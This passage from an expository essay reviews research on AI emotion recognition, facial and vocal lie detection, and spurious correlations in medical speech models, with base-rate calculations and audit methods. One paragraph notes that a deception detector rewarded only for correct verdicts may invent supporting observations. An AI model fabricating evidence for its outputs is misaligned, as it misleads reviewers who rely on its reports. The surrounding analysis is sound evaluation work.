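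Posed faces and matching tasks may measure shared beliefs more than what faces do. A short list of words also steers people toward the expected answer, because they can rule out the other words and cannot answer that a face looks puzzled or in pain. When people in five language groups described the standard faces in their own words, they named the expected emotion only about 25 to 49 percent of the time. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed, gasping face, which is supposed to show fear, as a threat.

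In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), whose abstract Bownds (2020) reprints, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues tried to get beyond poses and small surveys by using machine learning to examine how people behave in real life. They asked whether particular expressions go with social contexts such as weddings and sporting competitions in different cultures, and found sixteen that do. This is good evidence that facial expressions are not just local conventions, but it links expressions to occasions, and an automated judge of emotion needs a link between expressions and feelings. A wedding guest may smile out of joy, out of politeness or because somebody is holding a camera. If people fit their expressions to the situation, we would also expect similar expressions at similar events.

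Keltner and Daniel Cordaro have also revised the theory. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, they accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They also look for signals in voice, gaze, head movements, posture and touch, and in how an expression unfolds over time. If they are right, the results for faces are weak partly because researchers recorded little of the signal.

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), the most direct reply to the meta-analysis, accepts the numbers but rejects the conclusion that emotions and faces have no meaningful association. The association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 percent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. The reply adds that it would be larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had not left out some relevant studies, such as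 those that compare the same person at different moments.

### What remains in dispute

Both camps now accept that people make the predicted faces more often than chance. They also accept that no face or tone of voice corresponds one to one with an emotion, as Keltner and Cordaro themselves wrote in 2017. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the two disagree much less than they seem to think.

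Researchers disagree partly about whether a correlation of 0.31 is large. It is large for social psychology, where most effects are small. If half of a group is angry, half of the group scowls, and the two correlate at 0.31, someone who calls every scowling person angry and everyone else calm will be right about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. That is enough for a psychologist to conclude that faces and feelings are connected, but an employer who rejects candidates on this basis will be wrong about roughly one person in three, and more often if the emotion is rare. Measuring emotion badly can make a real link look weaker, so the true correlation may well be higher, but nobody can say how much higher without a better measure of emotion.

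Theorists disagree about why expressions vary. Ekman thinks outside influences alter a core signal. Barrett and colleagues think people adapt their expressions to the situation from the start, so there is no core signal to recover. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes another possibility, appraisal theory, in which particular movements result from how a person evaluates an event, and observers infer the emotion from those evaluations.

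These theories make different predictions. If social rules mostly hide the real expression, people should show it most clearly when nobody is watching. The judo fighters did the reverse, though they are one group and smiling may be a special case. If Barrett and colleagues are right, a model given information about the situation should do far better than one given only the face. They recommend filming people in daily life and also recording voice, posture, bodily changes and surroundings. They allow that this richer record might reveal reliable patterns, but conclude that nobody can currently read emotions from facial movements alone, however sophisticated the algorithm.

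### What emotion labels record

In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) criticize researchers for confusing three questions: what faces people make, how accurately others infer the feelings behind them, and how others respond to how a face looks, whatever the person feels. A model trained on observers' labels can be used to answer only the last question, but its buyers usually want to know what the person feels.

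In the early datasets, researchers told people which expression to make and recorded that instruction as the label. Pictures of spontaneous behaviour have no such instruction, so several annotators label each picture and the majority decides. Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026), in *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, note that annotators of AffectNet, a widely used collection of faces from the internet, agreed on the label only about 60 percent of the time. They compare the forced choice to calling a cyan object either green or blue.

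Many supposedly natural pictures are posed as well. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, a similar collection. They judged 46.5 percent of the first sample and 35.3 percent of the second to be posed, inferring this from clues such as a recognisable actor, a plain studio background, or a person looking straight into the camera under bright artificial light. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks were not raised, but people can raise their cheeks on purpose, so the test will have missed some posed smiles. They also sampled every emotion equally, although both collections consist largely of happy faces, so the percentages don't describe the collections as a whole.

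The distinction matters because software reads acted expressions more accurately. *What's in a face*, which compares untrained volunteers with trained actors, warns that developers generally validate facial coding software on actors' intense, textbook expressions. The accuracy developers report is therefore weak evidence of how well the software would read an ordinary face.

Khan and Stinson also ran two emotion models, one trained on each collection, on a separate set of faces. Among the people to whom the models assigned anger, sadness, contempt or disgust, 23.4 percent of those whom annotators had labelled White were smiling, as were 33 percent of those labelled Black and 37.7 percent of those labelled Southeast Asian. A reviewer can catch this error without any theory of emotion, because the smile is visible in the picture.

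*EMONET-FACE* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of faces generated with AI from prompts such as a 70-year-old woman "who seems to experience triumph". Generating the faces gave the researchers control over age, sex and ethnicity, but because no real person was feeling anything, the labels can only record how a face looks to others. Psychology experts rated 2,500 of these images for 40 emotions, with four ratings per image. Agreement between pairs of experts averaged 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

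Schuhmann and colleagues call this moderate agreement, which is generous. A related measure of agreement was 0.58 for elation and 0.46 for anger. It was slightly below zero for interest and concentration, which an employer or a teacher might want to detect. The researchers report that their own models match human experts and beat the general-purpose models they tested, including versions of Gemini and Claude. But matching the experts here means agreeing with them about as much as they agree with each other, which is not much. Even perfect agreement would show only that the models' judgments of faces match the experts'.

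### What a voice adds

Prosody is the pitch, loudness and tempo of speech, together with the quality of the voice, such as whether it is breathy or harsh. Software can measure the first three directly, and an overseer can check the measurements with another program. The difficulty, again, is inferring the feeling from the measurements.

Prosody is most informative about arousal, meaning how worked up a speaker is. People tend to speak louder, faster and at a higher pitch when they are worked up, whether from delight or fury, so listeners can't distinguish the two by loudness, speed and pitch alone. Voice quality and the shape of the melody may help, but they also vary with the speaker's age, health, language and habits.

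Studies of infants have the same ambiguity. In one, seven-month-olds distinguished sad faces from angry ones only when they also heard voices. Barrett and colleagues point out that the infants may have responded to how aroused the voices sounded without recognising sadness or anger. By 14 months, a caregiver's positive or negative tone affects what an infant will touch more than the caregiver's face or words do. This shows that a voice can convey approval or alarm, which is useful but much less specific than a named emotion.

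To show that a model detects anger in particular, a developer would have to compare angry speech with other speech that is equally loud, fast and high-pitched. The words would also have to be the same. Otherwise, a system that processes both sound and text could identify anger from a sentence such as "I want my money back" without using the tone of voice.

Acted speech makes that comparison easy to arrange, because actors can say one neutral sentence in several ways. But an actor who has to convey anger in a single sentence has good reason to exaggerate, and the label records only which emotion the actor was told to convey. Recordings of real conversations avoid this, but somebody has to decide what the speakers felt, usually by listening. If the listeners hear raised voices as angry, the model will learn to do the same, and it will score well against those listeners' labels whether or not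 the speakers were angry. Adding the face and the words may well help a model predict the labels, but it doesn't make the labels a better record of what people feel.

### Who has authority over what a person feels

If nobody can measure the feeling, no instrument can settle a disagreement between a system and the person it judges. In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) argues that the person should then have the final word, and tries to derive this from the limits of measurement.

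Inoshita defines the meaning of an expression as the distribution of labels that a population of annotators would give it. Some uncertainty disappears as more annotators respond, but some remains because people read the same expression differently. A small sample can hide this disagreement. If 60 percent of people would call a face angry and 40 percent would call it worried, three annotators chosen at random will all agree 28 percent of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and the face will then look like a clear case.

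The error has a direction. Let p be the true distribution, p̂ an unbiased estimate of it from a few annotators, and H a concave measure of disagreement, such as entropy. Jensen's inequality then gives

E[ H(p̂) ] ≤ H(p),

so on average a small sample shows less disagreement than the population has. A model trained on such labels can be confident about a face that divides people. Inoshita calls the distance between a model's confidence and what anyone can recover about the individual case the epistemic gap.

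A statistical fact can't by itself show who ought to decide, so Inoshita adds an explicit premise that if a system cannot in principle recover a quantity, nobody should treat its output as the authoritative answer. The person whose emotion is being judged also knows the context that gives it meaning. Inoshita therefore concludes that this person should have the final say, and calls the principle affective sovereignty. Where annotators hardly disagree, the system may have limited authority.

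This last concession shows a weakness in the argument, because annotators can all agree and still be wrong. Northeastern University gives the example of a diner who squints and furrows their brow at a menu because they have forgotten their reading glasses. Everyone who sees only the face might call it angry, and the labels would then contain none of the disagreement that Inoshita's argument relies on. The diner has a better claim to authority because they know about the glasses. They could still be mistaken about their own mood, but a label based on strangers' impressions of a face is a poor reason to overrule them.

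## Whether hidden facial and vocal cues reveal lying

Lie detection is easier to test than emotion detection, as long as the people running the test know who lied. No instrument can establish whether somebody is angry, but researchers can arrange to know whether somebody is lying. For example, they can hand a volunteer a cheque, tell them to deny having it, and record the denial.

The best-known hidden cue to lying is the micro-expression, a brief expression of emotion that supposedly appears against the person's will. Popular books usually say it lasts between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. An overseer could see one by slowing down a good recording, so the main question is whether micro-expressions are related to lying.

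### From therapy films to lie detection

Matsumoto and Hwang (2018), in *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent*, trace the idea that very brief facial expressions reveal concealment to Haggard and Isaacs, who ran films of psychotherapy sessions at different speeds in the 1960s. Sometimes a patient's face went from a smile to a grimace and back within three to five frames, or about an eighth to a fifth of a second, which was too fast for the researchers to see at normal speed. They suggested that a mismatch between these brief expressions and the patient's words pointed to concealed thoughts and feelings. The usual explanation is that separate brain pathways control deliberate and spontaneous expressions. When a person suppresses an emotion, the two pathways compete and the spontaneous expression briefly shows.

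The link to lying rests largely on a study of nursing students, described in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023). The students either watched a pleasant film and reported their reactions honestly, or watched a film of amputations and severe burns while hiding their distress. Untrained observers could not tell from the students' faces who was hiding something. The researchers said the telltale expressions were too brief for untrained eyes, and reported that four experienced analysts had judged most cases correctly. But they did not publish the analysts' procedure or detailed results, or give any assurance that the analysts did not know which film each student had watched.

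### Burgoon's six propositions

Burgoon (2018), in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, lists six propositions that must all be true if micro-expressions are to expose liars:

1. Lying produces negative emotions.
2. These emotions have outward expressions, including micro-expressions.
3. People cannot control their micro-expressions.
4. Micro-expressions are reliable and valid signs of lying.
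5. They occur often enough for somebody to detect them.
6. Once detected, they distinguish lies from the truth.

Lying can produce guilt, shame or fear, but Burgoon points out that it can also produce relief, or pleasure at getting away with it, and that a liar with little at stake may feel no particular emotion. Research on emotional expression suggests that emotions don't reliably produce the expected outward signs either. In one experiment, people watched the scene from *The Shining* in which Jack Nicholson's character comes after his wife with an axe. Both of the people who reported only fear made the standard fearful face, but only 1 of the 14 who reported only disgust made the standard disgusted face, and none of the 11 who reported surprise made the standard surprised face.

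Some evidence suggests that people cannot fully control their faces. In a mock interrogation, liars could not keep their eyebrows and the corners of their mouths completely still, even when told to. But these leaked expressions are often slower or less complete than the theory of micro-expressions requires. In a study of 1,711 expressions, researchers found no micro-expression that appeared in the upper and lower face at once, and only a quarter of participants showed even a partial one. In another study, of 78 public appeals for the return of missing children, the liars showed traces of happiness, but in full expressions that lasted nearly a second or longer.

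Those appeals also provide some evidence that liars' faces can differ from those of honest people. The honest pleaders contracted the muscles associated with grief more often, while the liars more often showed a slight smile. Yet in a test for concealed knowledge of a crime, the guilty smiled more intensely and showed less contempt than the innocent, the reverse of what Burgoon would expect from liars. A cue that changes direction between situations can't be used as a general sign of lying.

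An even bigger problem is that micro-expressions are rare. Porter and ten Brinke coded about 700 genuine and faked expressions and found that only 2 percent were micro-expressions. Burgoon describes these expressions as high-stakes, but according to Matsumoto and Hwang, the participants were looking at emotional images and responding with a genuine or false face. People might therefore show more micro-expressions when they have more to lose, but evidence from televised appeals suggests they don't. Ten Brinke and Porter found six micro-expressions among the liars and eight among the honest pleaders.

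In the study with images, only about 22 percent of participants showed any micro-expressions. If liars elsewhere show them at a similar rate, an expert who spotted every one would still miss nearly four liars in five. Real observers do worse. In a controlled study cited by Patterson and colleagues, people trained with a well-known set of tools for spotting micro-expressions detected lies slightly less often than chance would predict.

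Burgoon favours a rival theory, that liars under pressure stiffen. In two experiments by Burgoon's collaborators, software measured less variation in the faces of guilty participants than in those of innocent ones. Software can easily measure such a difference even when people may struggle to see it. But Burgoon accepts that fear, shame and high stakes can also make people hold still, so a frightened but honest person might look the same.

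### The study that found a difference

Matsumoto and Hwang think earlier researchers failed partly because they defined micro-expressions too narrowly. Nobody had shown that suppressed expressions last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second, and ordinary spontaneous ones seemed to last at least half a second. Matsumoto and Hwang therefore tested several cut-offs up to 0.5 seconds.

Matsumoto and Hwang randomly assigned 77 people either to steal a $100 cheque or to look at it and leave it. A uniformed interviewer questioned each participant at a mock checkpoint before they reached the cheque, so the would-be thieves were lying about what they intended to do. Participants earned a bonus and left early if they convinced every interviewer; otherwise they got no bonus and had to spend an extra hour on a questionnaire. Matsumoto and Hwang coded the faces without knowing who was lying, and analysed the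 three questions that the thieves had to answer falsely.

The results below show how many people displayed at least one negative expression, such as fear or contempt. The last column gives the accuracy of classifying those people as liars and everyone else as truthful.

| Length of expression | Honest people | Liars | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 seconds | 0 of 36 | 1 of 40 | 49% |
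| Up to 0.3 seconds | 0 of 36 | 4 of 40 | 53% |
| Up to 0.4 seconds | 0 of 36 | 12 of 40 | 63% |
| Up to 0.5 seconds | 3 of 36 | 19 of 40 | 68% |
| Under 1 second | 10 of 36 | 33 of 40 | 78% |
| 1 to 6 seconds | 7 of 36 | 15 of 40 | 58% |

There was almost nothing to find at the traditional length. The difference became statistically significant at 0.4 seconds, but the rule still missed 28 of the 40 liars there. The rule worked best when applied to all expressions under a second, a cut-off that Matsumoto and Hwang added after the main analysis. Fourteen of the 33 liars it caught had shown only expressions lasting between half a second and a second. Those are within the normal range, and an attentive interviewer might have noticed them.

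This is evidence that liars in this situation showed more brief negative expressions, but only weak evidence that such expressions can be used to detect lies, because the researchers tried several cut-offs on one small group and measured accuracy on the same people. They warn that combining the negative emotions may exaggerate the difference, and ask for a larger study with the analysis fixed in advance. Both researchers work for Humintell, which sells micro-expression products. That doesn't make their results wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to run the larger study.

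### Stress in the voice

Makers of voice stress analysis software say it can detect lying from small changes in the voice, such as a faint tremor, that accompany stress. In field and laboratory tests, however, commercial programs have generally done no better than chance at telling liars from honest people. Even a program that detected stress perfectly could mistake honest people for liars, because they may be stressed by the fear that nobody will believe them.

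### How test answers leak into training

Software can examine every frame of a video, so it might find facial cues that human coders miss. Some programs for reading micro-expressions have reported near-perfect scores. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (Varanka, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that some high scores were probably due to data leakage, where information from the test data influences training.

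The most common leak came from how the programs decided when to stop training. A neural network goes through its training data many times, and its test score rises and falls from one pass to the next. Researchers should fix the number of passes in advance or choose it using separate data. The leaky programs checked the test score after every pass and kept the version that did best.

Keeping the best of many passes on the test set inflates accuracy most when that set is tiny. One standard benchmark has 442 clips of 68 people, and researchers test on one person at a time, or about six or seven clips. A program that guesses at random among three emotions for six clips gets two right on average. If it guesses afresh 50 times and keeps the best attempt, it has a 99.5 percent chance of getting at least four right. Successive passes of a real network resemble each other, so the bias is smaller,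 but it arises in the same way.

Varanka and colleagues measured the damage with the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Averaged over the emotions, one model's F1 was 77.2 out of 100 with the leak and 49.6 without it. Another model, which its developers had tested properly, rose from 70.3 to 83.8 when Varanka and colleagues added the leak on purpose. They identified eight papers whose public code probably had the problem.

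Even a valid high score on this benchmark would not show that a program can detect lies, because the task is to name the emotion in a clip that someone has already cut out. The emotion labels are also often doubtful. Varanka and colleagues trained a classifier to predict emotions from the facial movements that human coders had recorded, and tested it on the same clips. On the largest dataset, it perfectly reproduced labels that researchers had derived from the movements, but its F1 was only 32.3 for the emotions that participants reported.

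### What counts as the truth in court

Other systems learn to detect lies directly, from videos labelled "truthful" or "deceptive". A widely used collection has 121 clips of defendants and witnesses, 56 people in all, with 61 labelled deceptive and 60 truthful. Zhu and colleagues explain that the labels come from case outcomes. A guilty verdict marks a clip as deceptive, while a not-guilty verdict or an exoneration marks it as truthful.

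A verdict is a poor record of whether someone lied in a particular clip, because it decides whether a defendant committed a crime, and a guilty defendant can still say many true things. Courts also make mistakes, and some of the clips come from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Before an exoneration, labelling by verdict would have marked the same kind of statement as a lie. Jurors also watch the people who testify, and if they distrust someone who looks nervous, the labels will reflect that distrust. A model can then score well by classifying nervous-looking people as liars.

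In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) tested one model that used only the video. It classified 82 percent of the courtroom clips correctly, but only 54 percent of the clips in MU3D, a laboratory collection in which 80 people were told to describe somebody they knew either truthfully or falsely. Miah and colleagues suggest that unrehearsed lies in court reveal more than scripted ones in a laboratory. This may be true, but the model could also have exploited flaws in the labels or differences between the kinds of footage. If clips of the same person appear in both the training and test data, it could do well by recognising the speaker. General-purpose video models not trained on these clips scored between 50 and 52 percent on both collections.

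### From one dataset to another

A detector that has learned what lying looks like should also work on new people and situations. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DecepGPT* with a system that examines video and sound and writes a short report before giving its verdict. They used MU3D; Bag-of-Lies, a second laboratory collection, in which people describe pictures; and DOLOS, which comes from a British comedy game show. In one DOLOS clip, a contestant falsely claims to have passed a toilet roll under a cubicle wall to Madonna.

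| Tested on | Trained on the same collection | Trained on the other two | Always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOLOS | 73.2% | 63.5% | 53.7% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 63.5% | 59.6% | 50.2% |
| MU3D | 61.3% | 57.2% | 50.0% |

The system beats guessing in every row, so it has probably learned something that carries over to new collections, but its average accuracy on them is only 60 percent. Its best result by far, 87.8 percent, came from the courtroom clips, where the labels are least trustworthy.

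The system is unlikely to have learned to use micro-expressions. It samples eight frames from each video, and courtroom clips average 28 seconds, so the frames are about three and a half seconds apart.

Huang and colleagues also collected 1,695 clips from four countries' versions of the television show *To Tell the Truth*. In each round, one contestant truthfully states their profession and two others pretend to have it. Two thirds of the clips are therefore lies, so always answering "lying" would be right 66.7 percent of the time. Their system's accuracy averaged 62.6 percent when trained and tested on clips from the same country, and 57.7 percent when the countries differed.

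A written report can make such a verdict look better grounded than it is. Song, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ThinkDeception* that a model rewarded only for correct verdicts may invent observations to support them, so they also reward their model when its descriptions match separate measurements of the face and voice. This gives a reviewer more reason to trust a report that a speaker's pitch rose, but it is not evidence that a rise in pitch means lying.

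The 2026 competition that Zhu and colleagues organised also tested how well lie detectors transfer to new data. Eighteen teams submitted results for this task, and the top three in the final phase were:

| Place | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.35% | 63.9 |
| 2 | 57.62% | 7.69 |
| 3 | 57.22% | 11.31 |

The F1 scores show that the accuracy figures of the second and third teams mean little. The organisers count a correctly identified lie as a true positive. By the formula above, the winning system must have identified about 25 lies in every 100 clips, while the runner-up identified fewer than two. Both were tested on the same clips, so the runner-up missed more than 90 percent of the lies. It still got 57.62 percent of the clips right because it called nearly everyone truthful.

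The winner's 71 percent is the best sign here that facial and vocal cues to lying can carry over to new data. Its developers used software to measure facial movements, described the measurements in plain words, and had a language model analyse the descriptions. But the best of 18 entries probably had some luck, so the method needs another test on new clips before anyone relies on the figure.

### Hidden cues compared with words

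Detectors can also use what people say, which a reviewer can read. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 3,653 models that used only the words. Where half the statements were lies, average accuracy was 74.4 percent, about the same as laborious manual methods of analysing statements. Large language models did no better than simpler statistical models.

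This research has many of the same faults. Only 12.5 percent of the reports used fully verifiable statements, and testing on a different dataset lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points. Many studies concerned fake online reviews, so the average cannot be compared directly with results from video. MU3D allows a fairer comparison because Miah and colleagues tested words, voice and face on the same clips. Their best models reached 68 percent from the words, 62 percent from the voice and 55 percent from the face. Facial cues gave better results than words on the courtroom clips, but the labels on those clips are unreliable.

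### What 71 percent means for the people it flags

Suppose a detector is right 71 percent of the time for both liars and honest people, and an organisation uses it on 1,000 people, 100 of whom are lying.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 71 | 29 | 100 |
| Honest | 261 | 639 | 900 |
| Total | 332 | 668 | 1,000 |

Only 71 of the 332 people it flags are lying, or about 21 percent. That is about twice the 10 percent rate before flagging, so a flag might justify a harmless follow-up question, but anyone who treats it as proof will be wrong almost four times in five.

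Research datasets hide this problem because about half of their clips are usually lies. With that mixture, 71 percent of the people flagged would be lying. In general, if a share p of people lie and the detector is right with probability a for both groups, the share of flagged people who are lying is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

Most of the people the detector flags are liars only when its accuracy, a, is greater than 1 − p, where p is the share of people who lie. If one person in ten lies, the detector has to be right more than 90 percent of the time. If one in a thousand lies, it has to be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

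Airport screeners look for very rare offenders. Starting in 2006, the US Transportation Security Administration put about 3,000 officers in 176 airports to watch passengers for 92 supposed warning signs, including exaggerated yawning and whistling while approaching the checkpoint. Burgoon cites testimony to Congress that 0.6 percent of 61,000 referrals to the police in 2011 and 2012 led to an arrest. This figure doesn't measure the accuracy of any one cue, because an arrest doesn't prove that somebody lied and the officers weren't looking only for micro-expressions.

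## Spurious correlations and three kinds of audit that find them

A lie detector that does well on courtroom clips may have learned to recognise nervous people or a type of footage. In that case it relies on a spurious correlation, a link between a cue and the label that holds in the data for a reason unrelated to what the system should judge. The reason is often a confounder, a third factor linked to both the input and the label.

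In an invented example, a hospital wants to detect dementia from speech. It records 100 patients and 100 healthy volunteers in two rooms, one of which has a humming fan. Most patients come on days when only the room with the fan is free.

| | Room with the fan | Quiet room |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 90 | 10 |
| Healthy volunteers | 10 | 90 |

The room is a confounder because it affects the recording and is correlated with the diagnosis. A model can ignore speech, answer "dementia" whenever it detects the hum, and get 180 of the 200 recordings right.

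More formally, let Y be the label, S the cue and C the confounder. If S predicts Y in the data as a whole, the link is entirely due to C when

P(Y | S, C) = P(Y | C).

Once we know C, the cue gives no further information about the label. Every recording from the room with the fan contains the hum, so within that room the hum can't be used to tell patients from volunteers.

### Why a held-out test misses the problem

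Suppose the hospital sets aside 40 recordings at random and tests the model on them. It will get about 36 right, or 90 percent, because the hum is correlated with dementia in the test recordings for the same reason as in the training recordings. Collecting 20,000 more recordings in the same way would only make the accuracy estimate more precise.

There is no data leakage here, unlike in the micro-expression research, and 90 percent is a good estimate of how the model would do on more recordings from the same two rooms with the same booking habits. At another hospital where every room is quiet, the model would call everybody healthy, including the patients.

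Testing at that other hospital would reveal that something was wrong, but not what. It would miss the problem altogether if that hospital had the same habits. To find the cause, an auditor needs a more specific test.

### Matching people on known confounders

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers began training models to detect the infection from coughs, breathing and speech. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) counted 93 papers with encouraging results by July 2022, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90.

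Coppock and colleagues then collected recordings from 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had a positive laboratory (PCR) test. Participants read aloud "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", breathed out sharply three times, and coughed. When the researchers randomly divided participants into separate training and test groups, their best model reached an AUC of 0.846 from the spoken sentence alone.

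The way people joined the study made this figure misleading. Some came through the National Health Service's Test and Trace programme, where most people took a test because they had symptoms. Others came from REACT, a survey of randomly chosen people, which supplied a larger share of the uninfected participants. Participants with symptoms were therefore likely to have come through Test and Trace, where infections were more common, and those without symptoms through REACT.

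The arrows below show what affects what:

- COVID-19 → symptoms → sound of the voice → model's score
- COVID-19 → joining the study ← symptoms
- joining the study ← age and gender → sound of the voice
- COVID-19 → some other change in the voice → model's score

Developers hoped the model would find a trace of infection that people could not report themselves, but it could also use symptoms, by recognising a blocked nose or a sore throat. COVID-19 does cause symptoms, so part of the link between symptoms and infection is real, but recruitment made it much stronger. Among people recruited largely because of symptoms, symptoms and infection had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.15 in a random sample of a population with 2 percent infected. Recruitment can even link infection to symptoms that COVID-19 does not cause, or to age and gender, because these affect who joins.

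Matching breaks such links in four steps:

1. List the factors that could affect both the recording and the label, and collect them for every participant.
2. Sort participants into groups that share all of these factors.
3. Within each group, keep equal numbers of people with and without the condition.
4. Test the model on the people who remain.

In the example with the fan, the hospital would keep 10 patients and 10 volunteers from each room, and the model that relies on the hum would get only 20 of 40 right. Coppock and colleagues matched people on recruitment route, gender, ten-year age band and six yes-or-no items, including cough, sore throat and asthma. The model's AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.619 on the matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people.

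When the researchers matched the training data as well, the AUC rose only to 0.635. This suggests that the model had not missed a better cue just because symptoms were so easy to use.

They also compared the recordings with a questionnaire about symptoms and personal details such as age and smoking. For this they assembled a test group to resemble the general population, in which 65 percent of infected people and 20 percent of uninfected people had symptoms.

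| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Recording | 0.733 |
| Questionnaire | 0.757 |
| Both | 0.787 |

On another research group's collection, the questionnaire's lead was larger, at 0.81 to 0.68. Adding the recording to the questionnaire improved the ranking slightly. But when Coppock and colleagues weighed the infections prevented against needless isolation, the combination was better in some settings and worse in others. The questionnaire also has an advantage for an overseer, since anyone can read it.

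Matching works best when people know the likely confounders and have recorded them for a large group, but it cannot control for a confounder that nobody recorded. To look for one, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. The replacement could not contain any trace of infection, so the AUC should have fallen to 0.50. For one of their simpler models, it fell from 0.60 to only 0.55. They think an unrecorded factor, such as background sound or an unreported symptom, may explain part of the remaining performance, but they do not consider the test conclusive.

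Matching can also hide a real signal. If COVID-19 made coughs sound distinctive, comparing only people who have a cough would preserve that difference but remove the information that infected people cough more often. Coppock and colleagues accept this because a questionnaire can collect that information more easily. The matched result therefore shows how much can be learned from a recording beyond the matched factors, which is narrower than whether the recording is related to COVID-19 at all.

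### Removing the signal and testing what remains

A second kind of audit starts from the developer's claim about where the signal is. The auditor deletes that part of the input, trains and tests a model on the rest, and compares the result with guessing. A model that still does well must be using something else.

*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a spurious correlation in the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of recordings for detecting Alzheimer's disease. In each recording, an interviewer asks somebody to describe a picture of a kitchen scene. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious body language.

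The researchers extracted the silences between words, joined them, and used only the first 35 seconds. Long pauses can be a symptom of dementia, and this kept the model from just measuring the length of each pause. They repeated the test on recordings in Mandarin and on ADReSS, a selection from the Pitt corpus that others had already cleaned of background noise.

| Recordings | Accuracy on whole recordings | Accuracy on silence |
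|---|---|---|
| Pitt corpus, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt corpus, after noise removal and volume adjustment | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |

A model could tell who had Alzheimer's almost perfectly from recordings in which nobody spoke. Removing the noise and adjusting the volume made results on the Pitt corpus similar to those on the other corpora. Accuracy on whole Mandarin recordings fell only from 81.0 to 80.7 percent after the same treatment, so it probably did not destroy the useful information in speech. Liu and colleagues conclude that background noise or other recording conditions differed between patients and healthy people.

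In another test, they trained a model only on participants' speech, then gave it only the interviewer's voice. It still identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1 percent of the time for the Pitt recordings, compared with 64.1 percent for the Mandarin ones. This test is less conclusive than the one with silence, because an interviewer may speak differently to someone who is confused, but the gap between the two collections is hard to explain without a fault in the Pitt recordings.

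As far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported this fault before, although more than 500 papers had cited the corpus. Yet when they plotted the frequencies in two randomly chosen silent stretches, one from a patient and one from a healthy person, they could easily tell the two apart by eye. People had missed the cue because they were focused on the speech.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, ran similar tests on five other widely used collections. They turned the sound into features in three ways, so each cell below has three F1 scores. Each score is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how common each answer is, and a perfect score is 1.

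| Collection | What the model predicts | Whole recording | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control | 0.72, 0.82, 0.87 | 0.82, 0.90, 0.90 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72, 0.69, 0.75 | 0.71, 0.68, 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.87, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.52, 0.59, 0.46 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.66, 0.75, 0.74 | 0.67, 0.66, 0.74 |
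| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.76, 0.68, 0.85 | 0.83, 0.71, 0.89 |

The results vary a lot between datasets. TORGO looks the most suspicious, because models did better on silence than on speech with all three feature sets. Loudness features mattered most in one model, which could reflect how close people sat to the microphone. But making the recordings equally loud did not remove the problem, since a model using silence then scored 0.92. For NeuroVoz, models did nearly as well on silence as on speech, even though its creators report recording everyone with the same equipment in the same surroundings.

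In MDVR-KCL, silence did much worse than speech and not much better than guessing, as we would expect if the useful information were in the voice. Jouaiti and Ma's statement that silence frequently matched or beat full recordings across all the collections is therefore not a fair description of this one. The exception came after noise removal, when the silence score rose from 0.52 to 0.87 with one set of features but stayed at 0.60 or below with the other two. MDVR-KCL has only 37 speakers, and about a fifth of them were in the test set, so one or two people could produce such a jump. TORGO is even smaller, with 15 speakers and about three in the test set.

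On DAIC-WOZ, models scored about as well from silence as from speech, but neither score was good. Only 66 of the 275 participants were depressed, so a model that called everybody "not depressed" would score about 0.66. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma used it to predict whether a recording came from a clinic or from University College London. They could do this from silence, which shows that recordings can reveal where they were made. If a collection recorded patients in one place and healthy people in another, a model could easily tell the groups apart by recording location, without detecting the illness.

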